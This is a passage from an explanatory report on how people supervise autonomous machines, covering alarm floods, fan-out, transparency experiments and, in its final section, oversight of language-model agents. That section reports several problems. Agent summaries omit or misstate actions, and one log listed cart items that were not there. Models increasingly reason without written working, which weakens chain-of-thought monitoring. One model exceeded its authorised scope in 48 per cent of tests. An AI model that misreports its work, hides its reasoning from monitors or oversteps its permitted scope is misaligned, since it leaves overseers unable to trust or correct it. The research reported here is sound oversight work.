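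Coactive design changes the machine itself, and Johnson and colleagues explain why with a comparison from the psychologist Herbert Clark. A musician plays the same music in a duet as in a solo, but has to play it differently because the two players must fit in with each other. Likewise, if a person needs to know a robot's status, the robot must be able to report it, and if a person can help with navigation, the navigation software must be able to accept that help.

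Johnson and colleagues (2012) say that designers must include these abilities from the beginning because they deeply affect the machine's algorithms. If a route planner produces only a finished route, for example, an operator can't adjust anything halfway through. IHMC's editable scripts for picking up a hose support coactive design's claim that better design allows more autonomy without losing control.

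Support of this kind raises the limit but does not remove it. In the earlier example, 30 reports an hour took the operator four minutes. If the vessels made 300 decisions an hour and reported them all, the reports would take 40:

300 × 8 = 2,400 seconds = 40 minutes

The operator would have to rely on standing limits and read reports only about exceptions. Whether that is enough depends on how well the vessels detect exceptions.

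### When the machine outperforms its supervisor

Reports are less useful when the supervisor is a poorer judge than the machine. Suppose an operator and a vessel each decide on which side to pass another boat. One side is right, the operator chooses it 90 per cent of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. If *v* is the vessel's success rate and *s* is the operator's, the chance that the vessel is the one in the wrong when they disagree is:

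(1 − *v*)*s* / [(1 − *v*)*s* + *v*(1 − *s*)]

| Vessel's success rate | Chance that the vessel is wrong when they disagree |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 98% | 16% |

When an operator and a vessel disagree, the operator should usually overrule the vessel if it is the least capable one, but overruling the most capable one is a mistake about five times out of six. A sensible operator will therefore intervene less as vessels become more capable, and will have fewer chances to practise intervening.

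The trade-off argument predicts that the supervisor of a very capable machine will keep the right to intervene but have less and less reason to use it, and will eventually lack the skill. Similarly, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that when AI replaces a person's own analysis, the decision-maker risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less.

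Shneiderman's view allows for a better outcome when people can check a result more easily than they can produce it. An operator who could not find the shortest route through 200 survey lines can still see from the chart that a proposed route covers all of them and avoids the shipping lane. A more capable vessel gives the operator better maps without weakening that check. Operators have no such check when they can tell whether a decision was right only by waiting for its consequences.

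On the coactive view, people will remain useful where their mistakes differ from the machine's. The 16 per cent in the table is an average over all disagreements. If the vessel makes most of its mistakes near fishing nets, which its radar cannot detect, the operator should overrule it more readily there and leave it alone elsewhere. Cummings's best operators similarly improved the search but not the tracking. People can help less in this way as the machine's remaining weaknesses disappear.

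Skill is also only one reason to give a person control. Suppose a survey vessel can finish mapping tonight by passing within 50 metres of several fishing boats, or tomorrow by staying 200 metres away. The choice depends on how much the survey's owners care about the deadline and about the fishermen, and steering better than any human doesn't give the vessel a better claim to make that choice. An operator who can't steer as well as the vessel can still set the distance, but needs to know how close the vessel actually came to the boats.

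## How much a supervisor can attend to

An operator who checks a screen to see how close a survey vessel came to fishing boats may miss something else meanwhile. A supervisor's attention can fail in three main ways. A display can show more than a person can read in the time available, several machines or alarms can require the same person's attention at once, or so little can happen for so long that the person stops watching properly. Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, hiding routine detail to make a display quicker to read leaves a supervisor on a quiet shift with even less to do.

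### Three levels of disclosure

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what a machine should disclose to the person working with it. Its three levels follow the three parts of situation awareness: perception, understanding and projection. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) sets out the levels and reviews experiments on them:

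| Level | What the machine discloses | Example from a survey vessel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Its state, goals and current plan | It is turning right to give way |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The other boat is crossing ahead, and the water to the left is shallow |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | It will pass 250 metres behind the boat, give or take 50 |

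Chen and colleagues treat the levels as independent, so a display could give predictions without reasons. But experimenters usually add each level to the ones below it, so their results show whether predictions help people who already have the plan and the reasons, but not whether predictions alone would be enough.

### Experiments with the model

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), college students directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent offered a preferred plan and a second choice. Participants completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In each set of eight, the preferred plan was wrong three times because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions, so someone who always chose it would have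 been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

People made better choices as the display disclosed more. They accepted more of the good recommendations and rejected more of the bad ones, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. Earlier research had found that such gains came with drawbacks. In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, for example, information about the accuracy and uncertainty of sensors helped people classify targets but slowed them down and increased their workload.

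Stowers and colleagues repeated Mercado's experiment with a slightly different interface and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. People again made the best choices when they had the most information, and their workload did not increase, but this time they responded more slowly. A few extra seconds matter more to an operator who has 180 seconds to turn a vessel away from a fishing boat than to someone choosing a plan for the afternoon.

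Selkowitz and colleagues studied people who watched for threats while keeping track of a simulated robot that carried supplies for soldiers. Adding predictions to the display helped participants understand the robot's reasons and anticipate its future state, without raising their workload. But the choice of display accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores for understanding and anticipation, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

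Adding a detail can undo the benefit of the others. Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy of robotic vehicles with an agent called RoboLeader recommending route changes. One version of the agent gave only the recommendation, a second added a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third also gave the age of the information, such as one hour. When people knew little about the alternative route, the reason improved their choices and made them less inclined to accept recommendations uncritically. When the age was added, they did about as badly as with no reason. They also reported more trust in the agent in the two conditions where they performed worse.

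An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret because the fog may have lifted. That ambiguity could explain the result, rather than the amount of detail. In a second experiment, where people had information about both routes, the reasons seemed to harm those who rated themselves prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) argue in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that the evidence for Chen's model is too weak to validate it. Different designers put the same kind of information at different levels, so experiments that appear to test one model may be testing different displays. They also point to the small effects on situation awareness and the lack of a baseline condition. Their criticism weakens the case for these particular levels more than the case for giving people reasons and predictions.

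### Licensed operators in a control room

Most of these participants were students. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, displays showed the activity of small automatic devices such as controllers and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. Much of this information appeared right beside the equipment concerned. The operators found the work less complex and responded faster to disturbances. In the second experiment, they rated their own awareness higher when spoken messages covered why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

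In the third experiment, the automation took over whole procedures and started the plant from cold. Separate displays listed its past and current actions, its coming steps and any alerts. Crews with these displays had no better awareness, no lower workload and no more success in reaching their goals than crews without them. The crews with displays also noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its state less often.

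The result may be due to operators reading about the automation instead of watching the plant. Skraaning and colleagues later cited one of their simulator experiments as evidence that disclosing information about the automation can overload operators and distract them from their main work. Distraction fits the results of the third experiment better than overload, because workload ratings did not rise. But that experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so we cannot tell which change mattered.

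Skraaning and colleagues add that some automation should stay invisible. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and drivers would gain little from a report on each wheel. Hiding automation is safe only as long as it never needs a person to intervene. Boeing assumed this was true of MCAS and hid it from pilots.

### What the reviews found

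The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers 17 experiments. Transparency improved performance in many of them, and only a few reported a higher workload or slower responses. Of the nine that measured situation awareness, some found gains and others detected none. Twelve used people who were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. None tested Johnson and colleagues' framework of observability, predictability and directability. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence about what displays should show, not about whether people can use that information to redirect a machine.

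Meta-analyses have produced conflicting results on whether transparency improves performance. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, summarise one by Sargent and colleagues, who found that transparency brought a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed, and made people depend more on the automation. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The result evidently depends a good deal on which experiments are included.

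In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) avoided some of this variation by combining six of their group's experiments, which all used much the same task. Participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of a program that recommended one. In the detailed version, they could see how the program had scored each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. On average, participants who had these details decided faster and more accurately, and felt that their workload was lower.

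| Experiment | Workload | Time to respond | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercado and colleagues | No increase | No increase | Better choices |
| Stowers and colleagues | No increase | Slower | Better choices |
| Helldin and colleagues | Higher | Slower | More correct classifications |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, small devices | Lower | Faster | More deviations noticed |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, whole procedures | No difference | No clear benefit | Fewer deviations noticed |
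| Tatasciore and colleagues, combined | Lower | Faster | More right advice accepted |

More disclosure therefore does not generally raise workload, although it can. Bond reported an experiment in which people became overwhelmed as transparency increased, and neither their performance nor their awareness improved. Response times have sometimes risen with greater transparency and sometimes fallen.

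### Agreeing with wrong advice

In the combined analysis by Tatasciore and colleagues, the details made people more likely to accept right advice and more inclined to agree overall, but no better at rejecting wrong advice.

An example shows how accuracy can rise without any improvement in catching errors. Suppose the program is right on 80 of 100 missions. With a basic display, an operator accepts 64 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With a detailed display, the operator accepts 72 of the right ones and still rejects 10 of the wrong ones:

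basic display: 64 + 10 = 74 correct decisions

detailed display: 72 + 10 = 82 correct decisions

With the detailed display, the operator makes eight more correct decisions but still approves the same ten bad plans. The display is therefore better if the program is there to help the operator choose, but no better if the operator is there to catch the program's mistakes.

People may treat a detailed explanation as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify a recommendation with a calculator at a small monetary cost. Those given more information verified less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. When the stakes were higher, participants checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice, but their workload rose. Checking less saves time, but it is sensible only if the explanation makes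 errors easier to see.

A display could instead show how confident the machine is, so that people know when to check. Two recent studies found no benefit from this. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, added confidence information to the vehicle task, but people were no more accurate. Pharmer and colleagues added confidence estimates to a program that advised students how to steer a ship away from a collision, and these did not help either.

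In an earlier experiment, Pharmer and colleagues explained to students during training which factors the program considered, so the explanation took up no space on the screen. The students followed the program's advice more often and steered more safely than those in a previous study. But the program had also changed to take the rules for preventing collisions into account, so the explanation may have caused only part of the improvement.

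### How many machines one person can supervise

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate of the number of robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the supervisor needs to bring one machine back to acceptable work. While one machine works unattended for the neglect time N, a supervisor who needs time I for each interaction can deal with N / I others. Adding the original machine gives:

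fan-out = N / I + 1

If a survey vessel works for eight minutes unattended and then needs two minutes of the operator's time, the fan-out is:

8 / 2 + 1 = 5 vessels

The operator spends two minutes on each of the five vessels and returns to the first after ten minutes, just as it needs attention again. This schedule leaves no time to change screens, remember what each vessel was doing or take a break.

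Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting. A vessel may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost track of it and has not noticed that it needs help. Suppose these delays average one minute each:

8 / (2 + 1 + 1) + 1 = 3 vessels

The formula counts the two delays because a waiting vessel does no useful work and may be getting into danger, even though the delays do not take up the operator's time as an interaction does. In a drone simulation, Cummings and Mitchell found that waiting reduced the predicted number of drones an operator could control by up to 67 per cent, and that lost awareness caused most of the delay.

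If the operator also needs a minute to get back into the picture before each interaction can begin, this does use up their time. Each interaction then takes three minutes, and even without any waiting the limit is:

8 / 3 + 1 = 3.7, or three whole vessels

Waiting time also depends on the number of vessels, so a designer can't measure it for one fleet and apply it to a fleet of a different size. Suppose the eight and two minutes are only averages, and the actual times vary randomly as queueing theory usually assumes. With four vessels, each request waits about 1.6 minutes on average. With five, it waits about 2.5 minutes, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. The simple formula gives five because it assumes that requests never overlap.

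Operators' own estimates are another way to set a limit. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes an agent that advised people which drone problem to handle next. People believed they could manage 7.54 drones with it and 6.83 without it. The reported *p*-value of 0.039 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. People may also misjudge their own capacity and discover the error only when something goes wrong.

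Military experience also suggests caution. Cook and Smallman reported in 2013 that attempts to put each operator in charge of more uncrewed aircraft, such as a programme for the Predator drone, had achieved limited success.

### When every machine asks at once

Averages are most misleading when one event affects the whole fleet. Suppose four vessels run into the same mat of weed, and each is eight minutes from a shipping lane. On an ordinary day, they would need eight of every ten minutes of the operator's time. Now they all need it together:

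| Vessel | Safe after, at 2 minutes each | Safe after, at 3 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Second | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Third | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Fourth | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |

If the operator spends two minutes on each vessel, the fourth is made safe just as it reaches the lane. If the operator needs an extra minute to understand each vessel's situation, two of the four drift into the lane. A designer therefore has to plan for the largest group of machines that could plausibly need help at the same time, and for how long each can safely wait.

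Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers and put many traffic lights out. Waymo uses remote assistants who respond to requests from the cars but do not normally drive them. The company reported later that month that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for a response added to the congestion.

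In February 2026 Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars for each assistant, although not every car is on the road at once. If a request takes half a minute, the fan-out formula gives the neglect time that this ratio requires:

(43 − 1) × 0.5 = 21 minutes

On an ordinary day, a car might easily drive for 21 minutes without a question. If it asks every three minutes because the lights are out, the fan-out falls to:

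3 / 0.5 + 1 = 7 cars

The half-minute and three-minute figures are invented, and the staffing figure does not show how many people were answering San Francisco's cars that evening. But the example shows how a ratio that works well in normal traffic can fail within minutes when conditions change across a city.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it decided to send the cars information about outages so that they could cross unlit junctions more decisively. This shortens the queue of questions without adding staff, but a person checks fewer of the crossings.

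### Alarm floods

Alarms can overwhelm the operator of a single plant in the same way. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people, none seriously. The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its investigation in 1997. After a thunderstorm disturbed the plant that morning, liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid overflowed through the relief system into the flare pipework, which broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable material.

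In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm had taken 30 seconds to judge, they would have faced more than an hour of work each:

275 × 30 / 2 = 4,125 seconds = 69 minutes

The HSE found too many alarms, which the company had prioritised poorly. The displays did not help the operators see what was happening either. The HSE recommended an overview that included a balance of the material flowing in and out, the kind of relation that an abstraction hierarchy shows. Such a balance would have shown liquid collecting somewhere in the plant, even while the display showed the valve as open.

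The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, first published its guide to alarm systems in 1999. It rates the number of alarms that reach one operator:

| Situation | Alarms | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal running | More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| Normal running | One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running | Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |
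| Ten minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |
| Ten minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

American and international standards use a similar limit and count ten or more alarms in ten minutes for one operator as a flood. Even if the operators at Milford Haven had shared the alarms equally, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes.

These limits are rules of thumb. Ten alarms with the same obvious cause may be easier to handle than three that seem to contradict one another. Counting alarms is still useful, because a plant's managers can do it before an accident.

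### When almost nothing happens

People also miss things when they have too little to do. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force was concerned that radar operators searching for submarines became less reliable as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this by having observers watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, once a second. Now and then it made a double step, which they had to report. Observers missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour of a two-hour session, 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the last.

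Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Most of it occurred within the first hour, so it can affect a supervisor even early in a shift. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* attributes it to undemanding work that leaves people bored and inattentive, but Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that keeping watch is hard, stressful mental work that wears people out. The cause matters to designers because a second task might help bored supervisors, while tired ones need a break.

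Supervisors of autonomous machines usually have more freedom than Mackworth's observers, who had to stare at the dial. In a 2013 study, Cummings and colleagues had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average they were distracted for almost half the time. The second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1 per cent below the best, because he kept switching back to the display at regular intervals. Brief, regular checks may therefore be a more realistic goal than constant attention. They work only if trouble is visible at a glance and takes longer to develop than the interval between checks.

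### Ranking the alarms

Ranking alarms directs operators to the most urgent ones. A common recommendation is to give about 80 per cent of alarms low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. If the alarms at Milford Haven had followed this pattern, about 14 of the 275 that the two operators received in 11 minutes would have been high priority. That is still a lot, but two people could have read them.

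The evidence for ranking alarms comes largely from accident investigations and engineering experience, and no one can test whether better priorities would have changed the outcome at Milford Haven. Ranking can also hide weak early signs of a problem. On a survey vessel, a small rise in motor current and a small loss of speed might each reasonably have low priority. Together they suggest weed around the propeller, but an operator who reads only high-priority alarms won't see either of them. Software can combine the two into a single, more urgent alarm if an engineer has thought of the combination.

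The HSE also recommended that the safety of a plant not ultimately depend on an operator responding to an alarm. For the survey fleet, this would mean a vessel with a failing propeller anchors or calls for a tow by itself if nobody answers its alarm.

### Management by exception

Under management by exception, machines run on their own, and the supervisor steps in only when something departs from the plan. This saves the most attention when departures are rare. It should also shorten queues, but Cummings and Mitchell found in their simulation that lost awareness still reduced the number of drones an operator could handle by 36 per cent. A supervisor who has not looked at a vessel for an hour has to work out where it is, what it was doing and what has changed before dealing with the exception.

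The method hides normal operation and any problem that the software classifies as normal. If a vessel's position sensor drifts slowly, the software may calculate that the vessel is exactly on its line while the vessel maps the wrong strip of seabed, and the vessel sends no exception. An operator who regularly saw all four tracks on the chart might notice that two of them no longer met.

Cook and Smallman point out that adding software to detect faults in the software gives the supervisor yet another system to monitor. There is stronger evidence for software that takes over more work when the supervisor is busy. Jessica Johnson's (2025) *Teaming With Technology*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, found that such adaptive automation reliably lowers workload and moderately improves performance. But it also hides decisions from the supervisor when the supervisor has the least time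 to look for them.

### Details on request

A display can also hide the details until the user clicks to see them. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the vehicle task, expecting people to study the details more carefully if they had chosen to see them. In two experiments, people asked for the details on only 41 per cent of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. They were no more accurate than when the display always showed the details or never did.

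People did not ask more often when the stakes were higher, even though a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more money. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never asked, and 12 always did. The participants were novices, and experts may be better at judging when they need more information. But the results give no reason to expect that people will look up the right information when they need it.

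If a system shows details only on request, people who do not suspect that they need them will not see them. The captain of China Airlines Flight 006 would have had no reason to open a page about the autopilot's remaining margin while he was watching the airspeed. A number that warns of lost control must stay in view or appear automatically, but the calculations behind it can be shown on request.

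### Waiting for a good moment

Designers can also make interruptions less disruptive by choosing when they occur. Iqbal and Bailey (2008) held back notifications until people reached a natural break in their computer work. People were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications appeared immediately. McFarlane (2002) compared four ways of interrupting people playing a simple video game. Letting players decide when to deal with an interruption generally worked best, except when small delays mattered.

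That exception covers many of a supervisor's most important messages. If a vessel will hit a fishing boat in 180 seconds and needs 45 seconds to turn clear, a program that waits 90 seconds for a convenient moment leaves the operator 45 seconds to notice, understand, decide and send a command. The program therefore needs a time limit for each message, which the vessel cannot supply if it has not detected the boat.

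Holding a message also keeps the operator from knowing that a machine is waiting. An operator who sees no questions on the screen may agree to take on a fifth vessel while three of the current four have questions in the queue. A small counter in the corner, showing the number of waiting questions and the time left for the most urgent one, would let the operator see this at a glance.

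## Software agents built on language models

A software agent uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to choose actions and carry them out with software tools. It can edit files, run programs, fill in web forms and send messages. The operator of the survey fleet might ask an agent to tidy a season's sonar files and combine them into one map. As with the vessels, the operator sets a goal, checks the work and steps in if it goes wrong.

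But the agent works faster than the operator can read. If it takes 300 actions at five seconds each, it finishes in 25 minutes. An operator who spends 15 seconds judging each action needs 75:

300 × 5 = 1,500 seconds = 25 minutes

300 × 15 = 4,500 seconds = 75 minutes

The language model that chooses an agent's actions also writes the final message describing that work, whereas a vessel's speed display takes its figures from a sensor. Some agents also delegate parts of a job to other agents and report on the results.

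*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, points out that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it. Because agents work fast and across many systems, a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow.

### Logs, summaries and written reasoning

The operator can consult up to three records of the agent's work:

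| Record | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action log | The software around the model records each command | Too long to read in full |
| Summary | The model writes it at the end | Leaves out most of the actions |
| Written reasoning | The model writes it before acting | May be missing, shortened or unfaithful to what drove the action |

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' summaries with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions with developers. The agents took 355,942 actions, and their summaries referred to about one in eleven. This method understates how much the summaries cover, because it matches each statement to at most one action. "I updated all the tests" would count as one action even if it covered twenty. In a second measure, a language model saw only the summary and listed the kinds of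 action it implied, which recovered about a fifth of the log.

A good summary leaves out routine steps like opening files, but includes anything the operator needs to know, like the deletion of the original recordings. About one action in 310 matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Summaries were neither more nor less thorough in sessions that people later had to correct, so the operator can't use thoroughness to tell whether a session went wrong.

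Summaries can also drift towards what the agent meant to do. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and test the result, but instead reads, edits, reads again and edits again. If its summary describes reading, editing and testing, all three steps match the plan and only two match the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich subtract one share from the other:

3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33

A positive score means that the summary fits the plan better than it fits the work the agent did. Summaries did not generally fit the plan better, but scores rose as agents departed further from their plans. The scores compare only broad types of action, so they do not measure how often summaries are false. The researchers tried to measure that with a second language model, which accepted 66 of 99 statements as true. A person who read the same logs accepted only 36, and the researchers drew no conclusions from the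 model's verdicts.

When one agent directs others, the operator may read a summary of summaries. If each of the two rounds of summarizing kept one action in eleven, the final report would cover about one in 121.

A detailed record of an agent's actions can still mislead the operator about the results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who was using an agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart and added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed all three items as in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

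### When the reasoning is not written down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This can show a supervisor reasons and intentions that a list of commands leaves out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring this reasoning a unique opportunity for oversight, but warned that it might be fragile and would miss some misbehaviour.

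The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability is close to observability, although the observer is often another program.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that monitorability is declining as several of the properties it depends on weaken. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. One of these properties is a model's need to write down its working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong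 competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and separately estimated that the time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

Models are getting better at reasoning without writing, partly as a by-product of better training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Developers measure its success by perplexity, and lower is better. A model has a perplexity of 4 if it gives every correct next word a probability of one in four, and 2 if it gives each a probability of one in two. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, as do models with certain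 changes to their architecture. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers more evidence for the link and asks all the leading developers to publish their figures.

OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It also calls its measures imperfect proxies, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out in ordinary use. But developers want better prediction for its own sake, so they are unlikely to give it up to keep reasoning visible.

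Supervisors lose the most visibility into decisions of moderate difficulty. Suppose the agent has two recordings of the same patch of seabed and must choose which to keep. A person might compare them for 20 minutes and make notes, but a capable model might choose without writing anything, so the log would show a deletion and no reason for it. The supervisor could ask for an explanation afterwards, but the model would be composing a new account, and there would be no notes to check it against.

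Many users see little reasoning. Only 11.5 per cent of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters.

### Variation between runs and versions

An agent may handle the same request differently each time because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Developers can turn this random choice off, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that the output still varies in practice.

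Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, cite a test called τ-bench, in which agents use tools to handle service requests. An agent that sometimes completed a task could be much less reliable when it had to succeed every time. How much this matters to a supervisor depends on the pattern of failures. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80 per cent of attempts. One always fails on the same fifth of tasks, such as those with scanned documents, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing on any task. If they try every task eight times, the first gets 80 per cent of the tasks right every time. The second does so on only 17 per cent:

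0.8⁸ = 0.17

Like the survey vessel that failed only in strong tidal currents, the first agent is easier to supervise.

Researchers often describe an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, expressed in human working time. Zhu and Cai warn that this figure doesn't measure how long the agent can safely work unattended, called its neglect time, which a supervisor needs to know.

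New versions can change an agent's behaviour abruptly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In simulations of computer work, the newer model also took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Both changes are improvements, but a user who usually checked on the older model after an hour would find that the newer one had already finished.

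Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, describes a seesaw in which models may be getting safer as they get harder to monitor. A supervisor may reasonably accept less insight into a safer model for work that is easy to undo, but not for payments or deletions.

### Plans, approvals, interruptions and standing permissions

Users of Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, can edit its plan before it starts, take over the browser at any point, and approve or refuse actions that are hard to reverse.

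A plan preview lets the operator correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. If the sonar agent's plan includes "delete duplicate recordings", the operator can tell the agent to move them to another folder instead. But an agent may depart from its plan, and developers sometimes treat the plan as an accurate prediction of what the agent will do. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research by He and colleagues in which involving users in the planning did not lead those users to trust the agent appropriately.

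Step confirmation requires the user to approve each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the default as deliberately cautious and says that Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and command.

Interrupting an agent helps if it is spending ten minutes on the wrong files, but a command can delete a folder in less than a second, before anyone could read about it in the log. Designers can give the operator more time to notice mistakes by making actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

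A standing permission is a rule that lets an agent take a class of actions without asking each time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for commands. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent had rules such as one allowing any Python program, which is about as broad in practice because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

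Users approved 97 per cent of the requests they received. That figure alone doesn't prove they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 per cent of the actions were harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of plans. They probably rejected some because they preferred another approach, not because they saw a danger, but the rejections still show that people engage with a proposal when it describes the work as a whole.

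### How well people catch a dangerous command

To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic ran a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The firm recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

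Testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89 per cent. The published comparisons between the two are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, so the testers would have raised the success rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

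Fatigue explains part of the testers' poor performance. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Sending people fewer requests might restore some vigilance, but because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, the trial gives no reason to expect that this would bring them close to the automated check.

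Developers whose own files were at risk might read more carefully than the testers, who had little to lose. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. The published results do not include how often the check blocked harmless commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions included a block, so the check lets most work through.

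Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. A language model graded the harm, and the two groups may have differed in users and tasks.

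### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that fatigue is one part of a larger problem, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs as follows:

1. To oversee an agent, a person has to follow its plan and judge each important step as an expert would.
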